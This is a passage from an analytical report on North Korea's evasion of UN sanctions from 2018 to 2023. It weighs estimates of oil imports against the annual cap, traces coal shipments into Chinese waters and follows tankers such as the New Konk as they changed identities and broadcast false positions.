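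| January to October 2019 | 221 | Almost 3 times the cap | Almost 8 times the cap | About 428,000 barrels for the year (Russia to November) |
| January to May 2020 | 56 | Nearly 600,000 barrels | Over 1.6 million barrels | About 106,000 barrels |
| January to September 2020 | 121 | Over 3 times the cap | More than 8 times the cap | About 143,000 barrels for the year |
| January to August 2022 | 45 | 264,000 barrels | 792,000 barrels | About 105,000 barrels for the year |
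| January to April 2023 | 46 | 287,000 barrels | 781,000 barrels | 158,000 barrels |

For 2018 the United States first reported 89 port calls by 30 May, then another 59 by 18 August. It gave the Committee three scenarios and said they showed that North Korea had obtained "far more" than its allowance. The tankers' average deadweight tonnage in 2022, about 2,600, allows a rough check. If the 2018 tankers were similar, 148 deliveries at one-third laden would come to about a million barrels. Even if half of the 148 were false alarms, the total would still have been around the cap. The first 89 visits alone would have been enough to reach it.

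The 2019 estimate is the strongest. Foreign-flagged tankers made 64 of the 221 deliveries, which alone carried between 560,000 and 1.53 million barrels. The estimate therefore shows a breach even if we exclude every delivery by a North Korean ship and assume the foreign tankers were two-thirds empty. Some of the evidence also came from Sierra Leone's government, which had little reason to invent it. In December 2019 its maritime administration notified the Committee of oil deliveries to North Korea by five tankers under its own flag, including the Sen Lin 01 and the Unica. It had reported none of them within the required 30 days, and the UN Panel of Experts knew of further, unreported deliveries by most of the same ships.

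Tankers made 56 deliveries in the first five months of 2020, a number they had reached in three months the year before. But the ships were larger, so the 43 governments estimated about the same volume as in the same months of 2019. By the end of September, tankers had made 121 deliveries, and even in the one-third scenario they had delivered more than three times the cap.

There is much less evidence for 2021. The 52 governments' 2022 letter mentions a submission made in 2021 and a breach that year, but gives no number of deliveries or barrels for it. China declared 91,909 barrels for 2021, or 18.4 percent of the cap, according to Asia News Network's *China says 91,900 barrels of oil, 18% of annual cap, supplied*. Declared deliveries don't show whether smuggling took place, so 2021 should count neither as a proven breach nor as a year of compliance.

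By 2022 the large foreign tankers had stopped entering North Korean ports, and smaller North Korean ships were bringing in the oil. The estimate for that year falls below the 500,000-barrel cap under the lowest assumption about how full the tankers were. At the letter's conversion rate, the 45 deliveries exceed the cap only if the tankers were at least 57 percent full on average, or 53 percent at the Committee's rate.

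### The 2023 estimate, step by step

A Member State gave the UN Panel of Experts images and data for 25 North Korean tankers, which made 46 deliveries to Nampo and other oil facilities from January to April 2023. Assuming the tankers were 90 percent laden, the state calculated that they had brought in 781,497 barrels and that imports had passed the cap around 2 April. This was the last estimate to give both a ship count and a laden fraction before the Panel's mandate ended in 2024.

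Dividing by 0.9 gives the total for ships loaded to their entire deadweight tonnage, about 868,000 barrels. Any other laden fraction can then be tested against it:

- At 60 percent, the total is about 521,000 barrels, just over the cap.
- At 33 percent, it is about 287,000 barrels, well under the cap.
- The total reaches exactly 500,000 barrels at 57.6 percent.

The claim that North Korea had used up its yearly allowance by the end of April holds only if the tankers were at least about 58 percent full. The claim that it would exceed the allowance by December can hold with much smaller loads. If deliveries continued at the same rate, the total would pass the allowance around the end of July even if every tanker were only a third full. But images from January to April can't show whether that rate continued, and the shipping pattern changed so much from year to year that it could also change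 within a year.

Another Member State estimated that North Korea had smuggled in about 80,000 tons, or 638,400 barrels, in the first quarter alone. This supports the general conclusion but not the exact number, since the first state's 90 percent scenario implies only about 500,000 barrels by the end of that quarter. The second state must have found more deliveries, assumed larger loads or used another method.

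By 10 July the Committee's website showed declared deliveries of 157,863 barrels for January to April, or 31.6 percent of the cap. North Korea appeared to have more than two-thirds of its allowance left, based on the official count alone.

### Do the objections hold up?

Russia replied to the first American report in July 2018 that the cap "had not been officially reached" on the numbers that states had declared. The UN Panel of Experts recorded this reply, which was correct about the official total but circular as an answer to the evidence. A supplier who hands oil to a North Korean tanker at sea is breaking the ban on such transfers and would have to confess to report the amount, so the official total would stay low however much oil arrived that way.

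Russia made a better point that September, when it called the American information "fragmentary" and said the results of US "computer modelling" were insufficient to halt sales for the rest of the year. The United States had supplied only some imagery, and for most of the 148 visits it offered only its own account. Russia asked for a full investigation by the Panel. The Panel found more ship-to-ship transfers, including by the Yuk Tung, but concluded in early 2019 that it lacked "the definitive evidence" that North Korea had broken the cap.

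The doubt in 2018 was about the number of deliveries. If all 148 had taken place, they would have exceeded the cap at almost any plausible load, but the Panel could not check most of the visits itself, and the count came from one government with a stake in the matter. This objection weakened as more evidence arrived. By 2022 the accusing governments were providing an image for every delivery on their list, which let other states check the ships one at a time.

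China objected mainly to the use of estimates. In 2020 it said that the 43 governments had not given "an accurate amount" for each shipment and that it was "neither scientific nor prudent" to conclude from estimates that imports had exceeded the limit. It used almost the same words in October 2022. Its objection was stronger the second time because the top and bottom scenarios for 2022 fell on opposite sides of the cap, and the main text of the Panel's report gave only the top figure. Two of the Panel's experts rightly had the full range, from 264,127.5 to 792,382.5 barrels, added in a footnote.

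The same objection fails for 2019 and 2020. The exact cargo of each ship was unknown in those years too, but the total was above the cap even at the lowest load anyone had proposed. A very imprecise estimate can be enough to settle a yes-or-no question like this one. China's standard would also have been impossible to meet because, as the 52 governments admitted, only North Korea has an exact figure for each delivery, and it was not going to supply one.

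In 2023 two experts said that the Panel could not distinguish illegal deliveries from the legal ones that states had reported. Some of the 46 tanker deliveries might therefore have contained oil that China or Russia had already declared. If they included all 157,863 declared barrels, the smuggled amount in the 90 percent scenario would fall from 781,000 barrels to about 624,000.

This doesn't help North Korea stay under the cap, however, because the cap covers legal and illegal oil together. The total is 781,000 barrels if the 46 deliveries included the declared oil, and 939,000 if the declared oil arrived some other way. In the second case, imports would have exceeded the cap even if the tankers were only 39 percent laden. At 33 percent, the lowest assumption, the total would have been about 444,000 barrels even with the declared oil added, so imports would have been under the cap at the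 end of April in both cases.

Better reporting by the sellers could have removed much of this uncertainty. The resolution requires a state to name the parties to each sale, and ship names would have let the Panel cross the legal deliveries off its list. When the Panel asked China for the required details of its 2022 sales, China answered that it had been reporting the amounts and would not provide the rest, because the Panel's reports kept leaking. The Panel had itself complained about the leaks. Still, a seller that withholds the details has little ground to object when others can't identify its legal deliveries. Nine of the 25 tankers in 2023 were on the UN sanctions list, which barred them from foreign ports, so at least those nine could not have loaded there legally.

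North Korea exceeded the cap in 2018, 2019 and 2020 even under the lowest assumption about the tankers' loads, though the 2018 count came largely from one government. It probably also exceeded the cap in 2022 and the first four months of 2023, but I would need independent evidence of the loads, such as draught measurements or seized cargo papers, to call that proven.

### What would a formal finding have changed?

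On 21 October 2022 the 52 governments asked the Committee to declare the cap broken. They wanted its secretary to tell every UN member to stop selling refined oil to North Korea for the rest of the year, add the smuggled barrels to the public total, and urge states to watch for further ship-to-ship transfers. The proposal would pass automatically unless a member objected within the Committee's usual five-day period. China put it on hold on 31 October, and Russia also objected.

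The wording of resolution 2397 can support either side. The stop order applies when the amount "sold, supplied, or transferred" reaches 95 percent of the cap, and that phrase is not limited to declared oil. But the same paragraph requires the Committee to update its public total as it receives notifications from states, which suggests that the drafters expected the figures to come from sellers. They seem not to have planned for most of the oil coming from people who would never report it.

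A stop order would have mainly affected China and Russia, the only countries that declared sales. The smugglers were already breaking the law, and the order would not have given any navy new powers to board their ships. It would also have expired in January, so a finding in late October 2022 would have halted legal sales for only about two months.

A simpler legal argument did not depend on estimating barrels. In 2020 the UN Panel of Experts stated that the resolution permits only deliveries that states have reported, whether or not the year's total has reached the cap. Two experts called this an unnecessary broadening of the resolution. If the majority was right, evidence that a tanker had unloaded mattered far more than evidence of how much it carried. That reading could support action against a particular ship or supplier, but only a finding on the total could trigger the order to stop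 all sales.

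## Why did images of coal ships in Chinese waters not settle the dispute?

Coal is often visible in satellite images, unlike the contents of a tanker. Ships open their hatches to load and unload it, and many of the barges in the North Korean trade had no hatch covers, so their coal was visible for the whole voyage. This left less room for argument about the cargo than there was with oil tankers, and the dispute shifted to what happened in Chinese waters, where most of the coal went. Chinese ports, shipping companies and buyers held the records that could have settled it. China most often replied that it had no record of the ships entering port, which was compatible with nearly everything in the images.

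### Following a cargo of coal

Investigators try to get images of the same ship at both ends of its voyage. The loading image matters most, because a ship loading at a coal pier in Nampo, Songnim or Taean is almost certainly taking on North Korean coal, while black cargo in an open hold off the Chinese coast could have come from anywhere. AIS tracks or further images show where the ship went next. At the end of the voyage, analysts look for a barge or a floating crane alongside, or for the same ship at a river pier with its coal gone.

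The simplest voyages to follow were those of self-propelled barges, which carried the coal all the way. The barges were more than 100 metres long, with a low superstructure and open holds. The UN Panel of Experts (2020) knew of none in North Korea's fleet, and a Member State judged that they were almost certainly Chinese-owned. One of them, the Xin Da Hai, sailed to Nampo in June 2019 with its AIS on, but its signal stopped on 1 July. Satellite images then showed it loading coal at Nampo on 18 July and travelling along the Yangtze on 29 July, and a later image showed it at a coal pier on the river after it had unloaded. An image of the unloading isn't needed, because the barge had coal at Nampo and none at the pier, and there are few places it could have left the coal except China.

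Another barge, which the Panel called "alpha", approached the lock gate on the Taedong River with empty holds on 22 October 2019 and came out a week later full of coal. Close-up photographs showed both its identity and its cargo.

North Korea's own ships usually stopped short of a Chinese pier and unloaded at anchor. The Tae Pyong, a bulk carrier of about 26,000 deadweight tons, made one such voyage in June 2020, and the UN Panel of Experts (2021) traced it in four steps:

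1. On 8 June the ship was in North Korea.
2. On 12 June it reached the Ningbo-Zhoushan area, where it stayed for a few days.
3. It then called at Longkou, a port in northern China.
4. By 1 July it was back at Nampo.

This itinerary came from the Panel's own tracking, which did not reveal the cargo. Satellite images later supplied by a Member State showed that the ship had loaded coal at Nampo and taken on humanitarian aid at Longkou for the trip home. According to the same state, at least 11 other North Korean ships carried banned coal out and legal aid back. The practice makes economic sense because a ship earns nothing on an empty return trip. It also brought ships suspected of smuggling into Chinese ports, where officials could have inspected them.

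Evidence of the transfer itself is less common. One good example is the Jin Hung 9, which a satellite photographed at anchor near Ningbo-Zhoushan around 20 April 2020, close to a floating crane and a barge with what looked like coal in its hold. The UN Panel of Experts (2020) found that the ship had been missing from AIS for nine days between two positions about two days' sail apart. Over the same period, its reported draught (how deep it sat in the water) had decreased, which indicates that it had unloaded something. Crews enter the draught by hand, so this is weaker evidence than a measurement, although a crew hiding a delivery has little reason to report a lighter ship.

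### How much coal was there?

The totals came from a Member State, and the Panel could not reproduce them from its own data.

| Period and route | Coal, in tons | Shipments | Average cargo, in tons |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| January to August 2019, all routes | 3.7 million | Not given | Not given |
| May to August 2019, Chinese barges loading in North Korea | At least 540,000 | 47 | 11,500 |
| January to September 2020 | At least 2.5 million | At least 400 | 6,250 |
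| 2020, Chinese coastal barges loading in North Korea | About 1.63 million | At least 155 | 10,500 |

In 2019 the coal trade grew from 928,000 tons in the first four months to at least 2.7 million in the next four. North Korean ships transferred an estimated 2.8 million tons, most of the year's coal, to small Chinese barges at sea or at anchor.

In 2020 the pandemic interrupted exports twice. The Member State reported a halt from around the end of January until late March, when three ships left the port of Chongjin with coal for Ningbo-Zhoushan. The ports on the Taedong resumed exports in late April. This timing has some independent support, because NK News says its analysis service, NK Pro, had estimated that Nampo reopened around 23 to 25 April. By 7 May North Korean ships had made at least 33 shipments. Exports largely stopped again in late July, so most of the year's coal must have moved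 in about five months.

It is unclear whether the 1.63 million tons carried by Chinese barges are included in the 2.5 million or are additional. The UN Panel of Experts wrote that North Korea "exported at least 2.5 million tons", which sounds like a national total, as the 2019 figure was. But the sentence appears under a heading about North Korean vessels, and the barges have a separate heading.

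Average cargo sizes give a rough way to tell whether the total of 2.5 million tons includes the barges. If it does, the other 245 shipments carried about 870,000 tons, or some 3,550 tons each. That is low for this fleet, since two of its smaller ships reportedly carried about 5,000 and 6,000 tons, and the Tae Pyong could carry far more. If the barges are separate, the North Korean ships averaged 6,250 tons, which fits better, and exports came to about 4.1 million tons in 555 shipments. It seems more likely that the barges are separate, but the report does not add the figures together, so 2.5 million tons is the safer minimum.

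The value of the coal is less certain than its tonnage. The Member State valued the 2019 exports at $370 million, assuming a price of $100 a ton. The UN Panel of Experts (2022) later noted a reported price of $88 a ton for one North Korean ship's coal, which would make the 2019 exports worth about $326 million. Both figures are for sales, before subtracting the cost of mining and shipping. The Panel also doesn't explain in its main text how the state estimated the weight of each cargo. If the state used the ships' capacity, as the oil estimates did, partly filled ships would make the totals too high.

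The Panel's evidence on the volume of coal exports became thin after 2020. In September 2022, the UN Panel of Experts (2022) said it had no data to quantify exports in the previous months. A year later, the summary of the UN Panel of Experts (2023) report recorded that ship-to-ship coal exports had continued but gave no tonnage. The lack of figures for those years therefore does not mean that the trade had ended.

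### Forty ships off Ningbo-Zhoushan

A published picture dated 17 June 2020 shows more than 40 North Korean and associated ships in the waters off Ningbo-Zhoushan. The picture is a Member State's "graphic representation" of where the ships were, and the state also gave the Panel a satellite image of each one.

A gathering of that size is hard to explain as ships sheltering or waiting for repairs, particularly since several of the ships had recently loaded coal. Images from that spring show some at anchor with their hatches open and what appears to be coal inside. Some were less than 2 kilometres from the Chinese coast, well inside China's territorial sea, which extends about 22 kilometres from the shore, so China clearly could have boarded them.

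The image shows only one day, so it can't show how often the ships came. It also doesn't show that every ship unloaded there. The UN Panel of Experts looked for other evidence and concluded in August 2020 that commercial satellite images and open sources "overall align" with the state's account. AIS ship tracking was little help because none of the ships the Panel was examining had been broadcasting at the relevant times, and most had not broadcast for at least a year.

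Later evidence made it harder to doubt that North Korean coal ships used these waters. On 18 September 2021 the Ryon Hwa 3, which the UN Panel of Experts had linked to coal exports, ran aground off Ningbo-Zhoushan. The Panel illustrated the accident with an image from the American satellite company Maxar, tracking data from Windward and a picture from a Member State. In April 2022 a Maxar image helped to place another coal ship, the Tong San 2, off Lianyungang, a port farther north. Investigators no longer had to rely on one government's word that the ships were there, but they mostly still did for what the ships carried.

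### What did China's replies contradict?

The UN Panel of Experts (2021) complained that more than half of its requests for information had gone unanswered. China did answer many of the Panel's letters, but several of its answers addressed a different question from the one the Panel had asked.

When asked about the ships in the June 2020 picture, China said it had no record of ten named North Korean vessels "entering or leaving Chinese ports". It added that it was not their flag state and had no further details. China's statement could be true even if every ship delivered a full cargo. A ship that anchors offshore, transfers its coal to a barge and sails home may never make a port call, and the barge that brings the coal ashore arrives as domestic traffic. China gave an equally narrow answer about the Tae Pyong, saying that the ship had not called at Zhoushan port in 2020. The Panel had reported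 that the ship unloaded in the waters outside that port and made its port call at Longkou.

The distinction between port and anchorage also mattered legally, because a state must seize suspect ships in its ports but only "may" seize them in its territorial waters. If the ships never entered port, China had no duty under that rule to seize them, though the ban on buying the coal still applied.

A Member State said that three Chinese ships, the Shun Jin Bao, the Huade 16 and the Xinjinyue, had taken coal from North Korean vessels off Ningbo-Zhoushan and delivered it to the Chinese ports of Bayuquan, Guangzhou and Caofeidian. China replied that the ships had been sailing between domestic ports, that customs had strictly examined their certificates of origin, and that their logbooks showed no calls at North Korean ports. It found no violation and asked for any additional evidence.

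The logbooks don't contradict the allegation that the ships had picked up the coal in Chinese waters, but the certificates might. If they were genuine and named another source for that cargo, the Member State was wrong. But the reply did not name the country of origin, and certificates in this trade had been false before. Indonesia told the Panel that a certificate describing coal from the seized North Korean ship Wise Honest as "Indonesian coal" was not authentic.

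Even an accurate record of the last loading port can fail to show where coal came from. In 2017 the Glory Taizhou brought 17,415 tons of anthracite to China from Nakhodka in Russia, and the cargo was declared as Russian. The UN Panel of Experts obtained documents indicating that another ship had first carried the coal to Nakhodka from Nampo in North Korea. China asked for evidence that the coal was North Korean, and Russia had not replied when the Panel reported the case.

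China's answers about identification numbers were less convincing. The Panel sent it a list of 65 barges that had probably carried coal in 2020, and China replied that their MMSIs had produced no valid information. That is possible, since ships in this trade did broadcast false numbers, but the barges existed. The Panel had followed one of them, the Chenggong 66, from the Chinese port of Nantong to Nampo and back, and had an image of it. In 2021 China said it could not look up the port calls of 35 North Korean ships because the Panel had not given their International Maritime Organization (IMO) numbers. The Panel pointed out that the numbers were on the IMO's website.

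The clearest contradiction is over the Hung Bong 3. AIS data showed it leaving Nampo for the Chinese port of Yantai on 26 July 2021, and a satellite image from 2 August showed it beside a pier there with coal aboard. Ten days later it was at Longkou with what appeared to be white bags. China said the ship had entered Yantai "empty-loaded" in July and left in August with fertilizer and other farm supplies. The two accounts agree on the ship, the port and roughly the dates, so they can't both be right about whether it arrived with coal unless someone misdated the image or misidentified the ship. The image of the coal came from an unnamed Member State. The commercial images published with it were from other dates and showed only what the location looked like, so a reader who distrusts that government has no second image of the coal to check.

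China's similar reply about the Thae Song 8 is easier to reconcile with the UN Panel of Experts' account. China said the ship had entered Yantai empty from Nampo in April 2022. The Panel reported that in March the ship had unloaded coal off Ningbo-Zhoushan and then anchored near Shidao, on the way to Yantai. The ship would have been empty by April in either account, and a port form that records only the previous port could well list Nampo, because neither anchorage is a port.

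By 2022 China had changed its wording slightly. It acknowledged that the Hoe Ryong, a ship on the UN sanctions list, had "appeared in the East China Sea", but said it had found no activity that violated the resolutions. The East China Sea is much larger than the anchorage the Panel had asked about.

### "Can be further corroborated"

Some of the doubts came from inside the Panel. In March 2020 "a couple of experts" added a footnote to parts of the coal section, saying that the information "can be further corroborated". Later reports attributed almost the same sentence to "two experts". The reports don't name these experts. China and Russia each had a national on the Panel, and the footnotes fit those governments' positions, so those two members may have written them, but that is only a guess.

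The footnotes' mild wording is hard to disagree with, since more evidence would strengthen almost any finding. They don't identify an error or the kind of evidence that would be enough. In the March 2021 report, they are attached to the total of 2.5 million tons, the picture of 40 ships and the count of barge shipments, but not to the individual voyages of the Tae Pyong or the Shun Jin Bao. The experts seem to have objected mainly to large claims that rested on one government's information, and it was fair to ask for more evidence for those. The lack of footnotes on the individual voyages doesn't prove that the experts accepted those findings. By September 2022 the wording was stronger, and two experts said that a paragraph about North Korean ships unloading in Chinese territorial waters "needs further corroboration".

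The best reason to take the footnotes seriously is that the source is unnamed. Governments often hide their role to avoid revealing what their satellites can do, but other states then can't judge the source's record or its interest in the outcome. Anonymity also makes pieces of evidence look more independent than they may be. If one government supplied the tonnage, the picture of the anchorage and the barge count, all three can contain the same mistake. Readers also can't check a small annotated picture in a UN report as they could an original image file, which records the sensor and the exact time.

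The UN Panel of Experts could partly get around this by adding commercial images. When a Member State reported a crowd of Chinese barges outside the Nampo lock gate in mid-2020, the Panel published Planet Labs images of the barges from 1 June, 5 July and 22 July, each timed to the minute. Anyone could look for the same images in the company's archive. A similar check for Ningbo-Zhoushan would need an archived image of the anchorage from 17 June, which clouds may have prevented. Such an image could confirm the number and sizes of the ships, but probably not their names.

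Together, the images and ship tracks are very strong evidence that North Korean ships regularly unloaded coal in Chinese waters. The evidence for how much coal they unloaded is weaker, and the evidence for who bought it is weaker still.

### Which records would have settled it?

Ordinary paperwork would have helped more than better images. The ships that received the coal should have had cargo records, and the terminals should have had records of how much they unloaded and for whom. Buyers had invoices. Chinese maritime authorities presumably had radar or patrol records of dozens of ships so close to the coast. A laboratory could also have compared samples from a suspect cargo with known North Korean coal, such as the cargo of the Wise Honest. A mismatch might have cleared a shipment, but a match would only have supported the allegation, not proved it, because coal from different mines can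 be similar.

The Panel asked China for the names of the receiving ships, their owners and the coal's importers, along with shipping and financial records, but could not compel China to provide them. Even bank records might not have revealed every sale. A Member State alleged that one suspected buyer, HongKong Great Fortune Development, took part in barter trade involving fertilizer, which would have avoided international payments. China said it had no information about the company "at the moment", although the company was on Hong Kong's public register.

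Cases in other countries show how much access matters. In February 2019 the DN5505 arrived at Pohang in South Korea with coal supposedly loaded at Nakhodka. South Korea detained the ship, the Panel boarded it, and Russia confirmed that it had no record of the ship entering its ports in the relevant periods. The missing record was useful evidence because the coal's claimed origin depended on a port call. A missing record proved very little off Ningbo-Zhoushan, where nobody claimed that the ships had entered port. In a separate case in October 2019, a South Korean court convicted four people and five companies over North Korean coal shipped through the Russian port of Kholmsk.

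A flag state can also investigate a ship and penalize it. When the Rui Jin, a Palau-flagged ship suspected of carrying North Korean sand, disappeared from AIS in November 2019, its owners and managers said it was anchored at Vladivostok. Palau's ship registry asked the port, which said the ship wasn't there. The registry then located it at Ningbo, issued a detention notice and struck it off the register in January 2020. This took about two months and depended on asking a few direct questions of people who had the records. When coal passed from a North Korean ship to a Chinese one, the flag states that could have investigated were North Korea and China.

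The UN Panel of Experts came closest to such an inquiry in China with the Qun Rong Xiang, a Chinese cargo ship. An image from a Member State showed it near three North Korean vessels off Ningbo-Zhoushan on 15 March 2021, and by 23 March it had delivered coal to the southern Chinese port of Qinzhou. Chinese investigators therefore had a named ship, a date and a terminal. China asked the Panel not to identify the ship while it investigated, and the Panel agreed. When the Panel published the name a year after the delivery, China said its investigation was "still under way" and that it had nothing to share.

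## What did the smugglers change as their methods were exposed?

Between 2019 and 2023 the tankers supplying North Korea took on false identities, passed oil through longer chains of ships and finally broadcast false positions. Much of the trade also moved into waters where foreign patrols could not follow. Some of these changes fit a pattern of smugglers inventing new tricks as investigators exposed old ones, but the pandemic, the loss of flag registrations and cost explain others at least as well. Some tankers kept using false names for more than a year after the Panel had published them.

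### From silent ships to false positions

Early methods were crude. On 28 May 2019 the Rui Hong 916, a tanker then flagged in Sierra Leone, made a transfer with a North Korean tanker at night in the East China Sea. The Rui Hong 916's AIS was off, and somebody had painted out the "9" in the name on its hull, according to the UN Panel of Experts.

Some of this paint was meant to fool a supply ship's managers rather than foreign cameras. That October the Yun Hong 8 met one of the ships that supplied it, whose owner had forbidden further transfers after the two ships collided. According to the owner, the supply ship's master gave the Yun Hong 8 paint to change its name to "Yun Hong 18", so that he could tell his managers he had met a different ship. An American patrol had already circled the supply ship twice, and the ship was soon receiving warnings about sanctions every few hours. The two ships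 still made two more transfers in November.

During 2019, more foreign tankers began delivering oil directly to North Korean ports. The Tianyou made transfers with North Korean tankers at sea in January and March, changed owners in May, and called at Nampo at least four times between July and October. These tankers were generally larger than North Korea's own, and delivering directly avoided a transfer at sea. They were also much easier to photograph in port, so this change seems unlikely to have been an attempt to hide from satellites.

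In 2020 the Panel found tankers taking over whole identities. C4ADS (2021) calls this identity laundering and distinguishes it from broadcasting a false name. At least one ship gets a new identity by deceiving the International Maritime Organization (IMO), which can leave its old identity free for another ship. NK Pro described a case in which the Hai Zhou 168 apparently obtained a new IMO number after major changes to its exterior. The Subblic, a direct delivery tanker, then used the Hai Zhou 168's old identity.

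By 2021 oil was passing through more ships on its way to North Korea. Between 8 and 10 August the tanker Sky Venus repeatedly pumped oil into small unidentified vessels, which passed it to the North Korean-flagged Sin Phyong 5. The company behind the Sky Venus told the UN Panel of Experts that it had never supplied North Korean ships and had sold only to a Mr. Liu, whose boats arrived with their names covered. Each boat was identified by a Chinese banknote with a serial number that Mr. Liu had provided.

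North Korea was also buying ships. The Vifine, a tanker that made direct deliveries in 2019, became the North Korean-flagged Un Hung and was at Nampo in June and September 2021. But most of the ships North Korea bought in 2022 were cargo ships, according to the UN Panel of Experts (2023). Global Trade Review's *North Korea scaling up vessel acquisition to dodge fuel import cap* (2023) puts the total at more than 30 tankers and cargo ships for 2020 to 2022, while NK Pro's *North Korea illegally added six cargo ships to aging fleet last year* (2023) counts 17 that had come under the North Korean flag.

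By early 2023, four in five of the newly acquired ships had been Chinese coastal vessels. Most of these had no IMO number, which investigators use to trace a ship's history. A Member State told the UN Panel of Experts in 2022 that North Korea had fitted out some cargo ships to carry oil in their holds or ballast tanks. If so, estimates based on tanker arrivals would miss that oil.

In April 2023, two tankers spoofed their locations, broadcasting voyages they were not making. The UN Panel of Experts had not seen this before in a North Korean case. Crews were also keeping transfers shorter and usually making them at dawn or dusk. A satellite that passes once a day has a one-in-six chance of catching a four-hour transfer, but only a one-in-twelve chance of catching a two-hour one.

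The smugglers may still have been experimenting in April 2024, when tracking data showed the former Diamond 8 beside a Malaysian tanker near Kuala Lumpur. Experts told NK Pro (2024) that this might be a test of a new spoofing scheme.

### The New Konk

The tanker New Konk went through most of these changes. A Japanese yard built it in 1991, and South Korean firms ran it on ordinary voyages for years, according to *We tracked a North Korean dark ship*, an account in The Conversation by Justin Hastings and two fellow researchers. On 19 June 2019, a Member State photographed the ship in the East China Sea alongside the Vifine, which was delivering oil to Nampo. The New Konk was soon making deliveries to North Korean ports itself.

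The tanker New Konk last broadcast its own identification numbers in October 2019, when its Sierra Leone registration ended. A flag state assigns a ship's MMSI, the number that identifies it in radio broadcasts, so a tanker without a flag has to stop broadcasting or use a number that isn't its own. In 2020 the New Konk used an MMSI that had belonged to the Mouson 328 when that tanker flew the flag of Palau, along with the name "M0uson", spelled with a zero.

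The real Mouson 328 also got a new identity. Tracking data had placed it in North Korean waters in May and June 2019. Late that year, somebody registered it as the Cherry 19, supposedly a newly built ship under the flag of Dominica. Maritime authorities withdrew the new IMO number when they found the application was fraudulent, but the Cherry 19's false papers still reportedly helped to register the ship in Thailand as the Smooth Sea 29 in October 2020.

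Because the Mouson 328 was sailing under another name, the New Konk could use the Mouson 328's old identity without the same ship seeming to be in two places at once. The Yuk Tung, by contrast, had used a number that still belonged to a working ship off West Africa.

The ship's size helped expose the swap. On 26 August 2020, a satellite photographed a ship near Dongyin Island, off the coast of Fujian, that was broadcasting the Mouson 328's old number. The New Konk is 112 metres long and 18.5 metres wide, while the Mouson 328 is 107.5 metres by 16.5 metres. The UN Panel of Experts found that the ship in the image closely matched the New Konk.

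In an image with 50-centimetre pixels, the two ships differ by nine pixels in length and four in width. The New Konk is about 6.1 times as long as it is wide, and the Mouson 328 about 6.5 times. Comparing these ratios still works if an analyst has the scale of the image slightly wrong.

In March and April 2021, satellites photographed the New Konk at the Fujian Yihe shipyard in China, where its deck changed from red to green. By early August it had left as the F. Lonline, a tanker supposedly registered in Belize. On 23 September it was alongside a North Korean tanker in Korea Bay, the part of the Yellow Sea west of North Korea. At least three vessels used the F. Lonline identity, according to Global Trade Review's *North Korea oil imports slump but illicit shipments widespread, UN says*, so even a complete track under that name could combine several ships' voyages.

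On 4 April 2023 a tracking database showed the F. Lonline passing through the Taiwan Strait into the South China Sea. The track was false, and satellite imagery showed that the New Konk was in Sansha Bay when the track began. The tanker Unica started broadcasting a false track at about the same time, and a third suspect tanker, the Shundlli, was broadcasting nearby. The UN Panel of Experts thought the crews were probably trying to confuse anyone tracking them.

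The New Konk then sailed north under yet another name, Lifan, until its signal stopped in mid-April. On 21 April a ship of similar length was in waters where such tankers were known to meet North Korean ones. This match is weaker evidence than the image from Sansha Bay, because length alone does not identify a ship.

Hastings and his colleagues also traced the New Konk's later movements. On 3 July 2023 a camera recorded it at night passing oil to another tanker, which delivered the oil to Nampo. The New Konk's false signal disappeared that day and soon reappeared in the middle of the Yellow Sea. False tracks often contain sudden jumps, and some even cross land, so an analyst can spot carelessly faked ones without a satellite image.

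The New Konk broke down later that year and lay in North Korean waters waiting for repairs. A signal with its IMO number appeared in the South China Sea in June 2025, but according to The Conversation, another ship almost certainly sent it.

### Where the trade moved

In 2018 most coal transfers took place in the Gulf of Tonkin. By the following year many coal ships were stopping off Ningbo-Zhoushan instead, and a photograph from 10 October 2019 shows eight North Korean vessels at anchor there (Nichols, 2020, *Photos capture North Korea ships sanctions busting in Chinese waters*). The new anchorage was in Chinese waters, but it was also much closer to North Korea, so the move would have made sense even without outside monitoring.

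At about the same time, tankers began to shelter in territorial waters, where foreign patrols can't go. A Member State gave the UN Panel of Experts examples from July to September 2019. Two of the Panel's experts later objected that the resolutions gave no state a right to follow and monitor these ships, but this legal dispute doesn't change the practical advantage of sheltering there.

From 2021, foreign tankers increasingly met North Korean ones in Korea Bay. In December 2021, cargo ships began making transfers around Ch'o-do, an island 50 kilometres south-west of Nampo, sometimes with three ships and what may have been floating cranes. By 2023, the Panel had also seen transfers farther north, around Sokdo-ri. Both places are in North Korea's territorial waters, where foreign patrols can't operate but satellites can still take pictures.

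The smugglers kept using Sansha Bay throughout. The Panel had reported since 2020 that direct delivery tankers sheltered in the bay, and an image from 6 January 2023 shows several still there. When the Panel asked China for help that year, China replied that it was still investigating. Its preliminary finding was that the New Konk, the Unica, the Diamond 8 and the Shundlli had "no records of port entry and exit in China since 2020".

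The New Konk had been in a Chinese shipyard in 2021, so China's reply can't mean that the tanker had stayed out of the country. The reply could still be accurate if the visit was recorded under the name F. Lonline, or if a shipyard stop doesn't count as a port call. Some of the deception may not have been aimed at investigators. James Byrne, a researcher at the British think tank RUSI, argues in RUSI's *Sailing in the dark* (2022) that part of the attraction of false identities is that they let the Chinese authorities keep up the fiction that smugglers are not visiting their waters.

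### Did exposure cause the changes?

The table counts both patrol sightings and Panel reports as exposure. Crews often know at once that a patrol has spotted them, but a Panel report comes out months later, and its main readers are governments, ship registries and traders.

| Change | When | Does exposure fit the timing? | What else fits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIS off, names painted over | Common by 2018 | Partly, as a response to patrols | The 2017 ban on transfers; deceiving a ship's own managers |
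| Direct deliveries | 2019 | Poorly | Lower cost; port bans on listed ships |
| Shelter in Chinese waters | 2019 | Well, as a response to patrols | Shorter voyages for coal ships |
| Identity swaps | Late 2019 and 2020 | Well | Loss of flags in October 2019 |
| Transfers off North Korea's coast | From July 2020 | Poorly | The COVID-19 border closure |
| Longer chains of ships | 2021 | Partly | The border closure, which added a transfer |
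| Buying more ships | 2021 and 2022 | Poorly | Loss of flags; the border closure |
| Location spoofing | April 2023 | Well | Ships elsewhere already used it |

Cost helps separate some of these explanations. Direct deliveries were cheaper per barrel, so smugglers had reason to adopt them whether or not anyone was watching. Forging a registration, repainting a ship and paying extra middlemen cost money and bring in no additional oil, so the purpose was presumably concealment, though it may have been from suppliers, banks or port officials as much as from the Panel.

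The pandemic explains the move away from North Korean ports better than anything investigators did. After Nampo apparently closed to foreign ships in July 2020, foreign tankers met North Korean ones in the country's exclusive economic zone and elsewhere instead of delivering to its ports, according to the UN Panel of Experts. The Diamond 8, which had often delivered to those ports, was photographed offshore beside a North Korean tanker in August 2021.

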